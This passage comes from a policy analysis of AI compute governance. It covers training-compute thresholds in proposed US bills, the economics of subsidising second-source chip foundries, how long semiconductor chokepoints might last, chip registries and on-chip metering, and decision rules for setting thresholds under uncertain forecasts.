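The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 and lets the new regulator raise it but not lower it, which suits the first purpose much better than the second. Before raising it, the regulator would have to consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency and the cost of training. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other federal proposals. None of the three is law. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government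 limit how fast developers increase their "inputs", which could presumably include computing power.

### When a second source is worth a subsidy

Subsidies for a second source are a form of insurance, so their value depends on how likely a disruption is. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) estimates this for chip foundries. In each period of the model, foundries invest in research to move up one process node, then decide where to build capacity. A trade disruption may follow, and while it lasts a foundry can sell only where it has factories. Building capacity in the United States costs 7.5% more than in East Asia.

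If disruption is unlikely, the best US subsidy is small, because American taxpayers bear the whole cost while buyers everywhere share the benefit. If the risk of disruption is 35%, the best subsidy is 25% of the investment, the rate offered by the US CHIPS Act of 2022. That subsidy raises American consumers' welfare by 6%. Only 15% of the gain comes from faster innovation, so in this model the main reason for the subsidy is to have capacity at home.

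The best subsidy also depends on how many leading producers there are. Holding technology fixed and assuming a 20% risk, Miao finds that the best subsidy is 9.4% with two leading producers, for a welfare gain of 1.0%, and 19.7% with only one, for a gain of 4.3%. TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced production, so the market is closer to the single-producer case.

The 35% is the model's risk of a trade disruption in each period, not the chance that one ever happens. If each period's risk is independent, a 35% risk makes at least one disruption in five periods 88% likely. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a single disruption over the next couple of decades would need to use a much lower risk per period.

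On the other hand, Miao assumes foundries can adjust their capacity freely from one period to the next. Rebuilding lost production takes years, so a long disruption could do more damage than the model implies, and a 25% subsidy could be worthwhile at a lower risk of disruption.

#### Keeping the factory open

In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew look at the same decision from the foundry's side. They use industry data from 2004 to 2015 to simulate building TSMC's Fab 14 in the United States instead of Taiwan. The American factory would have needed $1.2 billion more investment, which subsidies as generous as those in the CHIPS Act would roughly have covered. But it would also have earned $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion less profit, with most of the shortfall in later years.

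In the early years, few other foundries can make the same chips as the American factory, and being near American customers partly offsets its higher production costs. Later, more foundries master the technology, demand shifts towards Asia, and the American factory struggles to compete.

Grants for construction don't solve this problem. A factory is only useful as insurance if it is still running when the disruption comes, so a payment for each working chip, or a long-term purchase commitment, may work better. Tariffs also work in Zhuo and Tiew's simulation, making the American factory $5.9 billion more profitable than the Taiwanese one. But tariffs can raise the price of chips for American buyers, and the model doesn't measure how much buyers lose.

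The learning rate has a small effect on the decision. Suppose the second source has made 125 wafers for every 1,000 the leader has made. Goldberg and colleagues' lowest estimate of the learning rate, 4.5%, counts only a foundry's own output on a node as experience. At that rate, the second source's costs are 15% higher than the leader's. At their highest estimate, which includes learning from the leader, they are about 60% higher. For a chip like Nvidia's B200, which has $900 of logic and a price of about $35,000, the difference is $135 or $560. A government could cover the larger amount on a million chips a year for $560 million.

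Packaging and memory can matter far more. Suppose a subsidy costs $5 billion a year and would prevent a loss of $20 billion in a year of disruption. It pays for itself if the yearly risk of disruption is above 25%. But if the second source sends most of its wafers to Taiwan for packaging, and plants elsewhere can package only 40% of its wafers, the subsidy prevents a loss of just $8 billion and the risk has to exceed 62.5%. TSMC does about 90% of this type of packaging, so a subsidy for foundries alone could buy much less protection than it appears to.

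#### What happens to regulators' leverage

A second source of chips makes supply more secure but can weaken compute governance, which is easier with few suppliers. If a control works only when every producing country enforces it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the control has an 81% chance of working with two countries and a 66% chance with four.

The conflict is much weaker if the new factory belongs to an existing producer or is in a country that already enforces the rules. TSMC's plants in Arizona protect against a blockade of Taiwan without adding a firm for regulators to deal with. Subsidies for Samsung or Intel add a firm, but not one under an unfriendly government. The conflict is strongest when every large country pays for its own supply chain, because each then has less reason to fear being cut off.

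Miao also studies the CHIPS Act's ban on funding recipients expanding in China. The ban reduces what Chinese foundries can learn from foreign ones, but it reserves Chinese customers for domestic foundries during a disruption. Whether it slows Chinese foundries down depends on how much learning it prevents and how large their home market is.

### Monitoring production before the chokepoints weaken

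Plans to monitor chip production rely on there being few producers. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three firms, whereas each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would start with a registry of uniquely numbered chips and later add random audits and monitoring features inside the chips. Countries without certified AI regulation couldn't import advanced chips.

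*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also track new chips as factories make them, and allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored buildings.

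By the cost formula, sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit on unmonitored chips supports the ban well. But the same chips could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a developer could skip the approval step without exceeding the chip limit.

Falling costs would make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under Epoch AI's interval for how fast costs fall, the same computing power would cost between $40,000 and $107,000 in 2030, which many small businesses could afford. One server with eight of Nvidia's B200s already exceeds the limit.

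The low limit also means that the dominance of TSMC and ASML is not enough to enforce such a treaty. A developer could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days with only about 325 H100-equivalents, and Huawei is making the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 without the best chipmaking machines. The treaty would therefore have to cover SMIC and other makers of older chips too, which is one reason why China's participation is essential.

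#### How long each chokepoint might last

Learning rates give a rough idea of how long a rival would take to match the leaders' yields. If the cost of a working chip falls only because yield rises, the number of doublings of cumulative output a rival needs is

doublings = ln(target yield / current yield) / −ln(1 − learning rate)

The table uses learning rates of 28% and 14%, close to the highest and lowest that Irwin and Klenow found for different generations of memory chips. Each row also depends on an assumption about how fast output grows.

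| Step | Yield to be gained | Growth in output | Fast learning | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 65% to 90% | Cumulative output doubles every year | 1 year | 2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory (CXMT) | 25% to 70% | Expected expansion to the end of 2028, then level output | 2 years | 20 years |
| Processors at 7 nanometres (SMIC) | 26% to 90% | Cumulative output doubles every two years | 8 years | 16 years |
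| EUV lithography machines | No commercial output yet | – | No estimate | No estimate |

The learning rate matters most for memory. With fast learning, CXMT reaches SK hynix's yield around the start of 2029, just as CXMT's expansion ends. With slow learning, it has closed only part of the gap by then, and each further doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. The 20 years would be shorter if CXMT kept adding capacity.

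For SMIC, both figures are probably too optimistic, because without EUV machines its yield may never reach 90%. Even at 90% yield, its chips would be well behind TSMC's newest.

The pace of research is a better basis than an experience curve for forecasting when the EUV chokepoint will end, because a rival has to invent the machine before it can learn from making it. If a usable machine would take ten years at the present pace, the plausible effects of export controls on innovation (from 18% faster to 15% slower) would change that to between 8.5 and 12 years.

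To make frontier chips on its own, a country must be able to do every step of production, so it depends on foreign suppliers until the last chokepoint is gone. Fast learning in memory and packaging would greatly increase the number of older chips China can make, but it wouldn't end the advantage of having EUV machines. A policy that depends on a lead at the frontier can therefore work for longer than a treaty that has to account for every chip.

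#### What to build first

Ansari rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term, but on-chip metering, in which a chip records how many operations it performs, still needs research. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and metered chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. If work started today, metered chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the table, the packaging chokepoint is gone by then under either learning rate, the memory chokepoint is gone if learning is fast, and SMIC could be close to good yields on older processors.

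This supports starting a registry now, whatever the learning rate turns out to be. Total AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, a registry that recorded only new chips would cover 70% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 91% after two. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, those shares would be 33% and 56%. But at the faster rate, each year of delay more than triples the computing power left unrecorded.

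The case for metering depends more on the forecast. It is strongest if EUV machines and advanced foundries remain scarce into the late 2030s, because the firms that control them could ensure that nearly all new frontier chips had meters. If several countries could make competitive chips by 2034, developers could avoid metering by buying elsewhere.

An agreement could also limit production directly, and the effect on costs would depend on whether they follow a time trend or an experience curve. Suppose the agreement froze yearly sales of computing power at today's level. After growth of 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales are about 60% of everything sold so far, so five more years at that level would quadruple the cumulative total. On the experience curve with b at 0.44, performance per dollar would improve only 1.8-fold, and the chips for 10^26 operations would cost $28 million to supply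 at today's margins. On the time trend, they would cost $7 million. The limit would therefore slow the spread of cheap computing if experience drives costs, but would mostly just limit quantity if outside progress does. In both cases, scarcity would push market prices above these figures.

### Choosing when the models disagree

Suppose a legislature has to decide now what its threshold will be in five years, and wants the threshold to keep applying only to training runs that use up at least $52 million of chips. The table shows the chip cost of reaching three possible thresholds.

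| Threshold | Experience curve with a slowdown | 49% a year | 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $21 million | $7 million | $4 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | $108 million | $35 million | $21 million |
| 10^27 | $216 million | $71 million | $41 million |

To use expected value, the legislature gives each column a probability and picks the threshold with the smallest average error. If it measures error in doublings from $52 million and considers the three columns equally likely, 10^27 is slightly better, with an average error of 0.94 against 0.98 for 5 × 10^26. If it gives the slowdown a probability of one half and splits the rest equally, 5 × 10^26 is clearly better.

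Under the least-regret rule, the legislature picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, and it needs no probabilities to do so. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. A legislature that knew the future could hit $52 million exactly, so the regret here is the error. In the worst case, a threshold of 5 × 10^26 is off by a factor of 2.5, 10^27 by a factor of 4.1, and the current 10^26 by a factor of nearly 13.

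Expected value makes better use of evidence when there is any, but past data are weak evidence about which equation will hold after a slowdown. Least regret avoids this problem but depends on the most extreme cases in the table. That does little harm here, because the exact least-regret threshold is about 5.5 × 10^26 for the three forecasts and about 4 × 10^26 for the wider range of 1.1-fold to 15-fold. In other decisions, one far-fetched scenario could determine the result.

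#### Review dates and triggers

A regulator that can revise its rules doesn't need an accurate forecast for 2031. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether the legislature should update the threshold. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would require similar annual recommendations from 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

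The July FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and at least 180 days between publishing a change and applying it, so a threshold could go two and a half years without an update. In that time, hardware that improved by 66% a year would cut the cost of reaching the threshold 3.6-fold, while algorithms that improved threefold a year would cut the computing needed for a given capability nearly 16-fold. A two-year review cycle is therefore adequate for hardware but too slow for algorithms, unless the regulator can also act on the results of capability tests.

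Reviews help only if someone acts on them. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law but had still not committed to doing so. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a middle option, in which the legislature sets a basic definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update.

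An automatic trigger would be faster. The law could double the threshold whenever the cost of a fixed amount of computing halved, unless the agency objected. The cost index would have to average prices over several years and use a fixed number format. A trigger based on 2026 rental prices would have lowered the threshold because of a memory shortage, and one that ignored number formats would raise it too quickly.

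Periodic reviews suit decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a threshold that a regulator can raise next year with little harm done. Sastry and colleagues recommend them for controls on computing technology, since a limit that affects only industrial data centres today could affect ordinary users later. A regulator can't easily find chips it failed to record this year, so it makes sense to set up the registry before the forecast is settled. A foundry takes years to build, so a government can pay subsidies in stages and stop if the foundry's yields stay low or if nobody builds the packaging plants it needs.

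### What to watch

| If this turns out to be true | It favours | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keeps improving by about 49% a year or more | Regular increases in thresholds meant for the richest developers | Performance per dollar at a fixed number format, over a full chip generation |
| Experience drives costs, and growth in output slows | Smaller increases | Whether performance per dollar slows after sales of computing power do |
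| Algorithms improve about threefold a year | Capability tests alongside the threshold | Fewest training operations used to match the previous year's best model |
| A trade disruption is likely | Subsidies for foundries, packaging and memory together | Share of finished AI chips that could be made without Taiwan |
| TSMC keeps nearly all advanced production | A larger subsidy, for a second producer in an allied country | TSMC's share at the newest nodes, and Samsung's yields |
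| American factories lose money as their technology ages | Payments per working chip instead of construction grants | How full the factories are five years after opening |
| Chinese memory makers learn fast | An early registry that includes Chinese producers | CXMT's yield for high-bandwidth memory |
| EUV machines stay scarce into the late 2030s | Investment in on-chip metering | A rival EUV machine making chips in volume |
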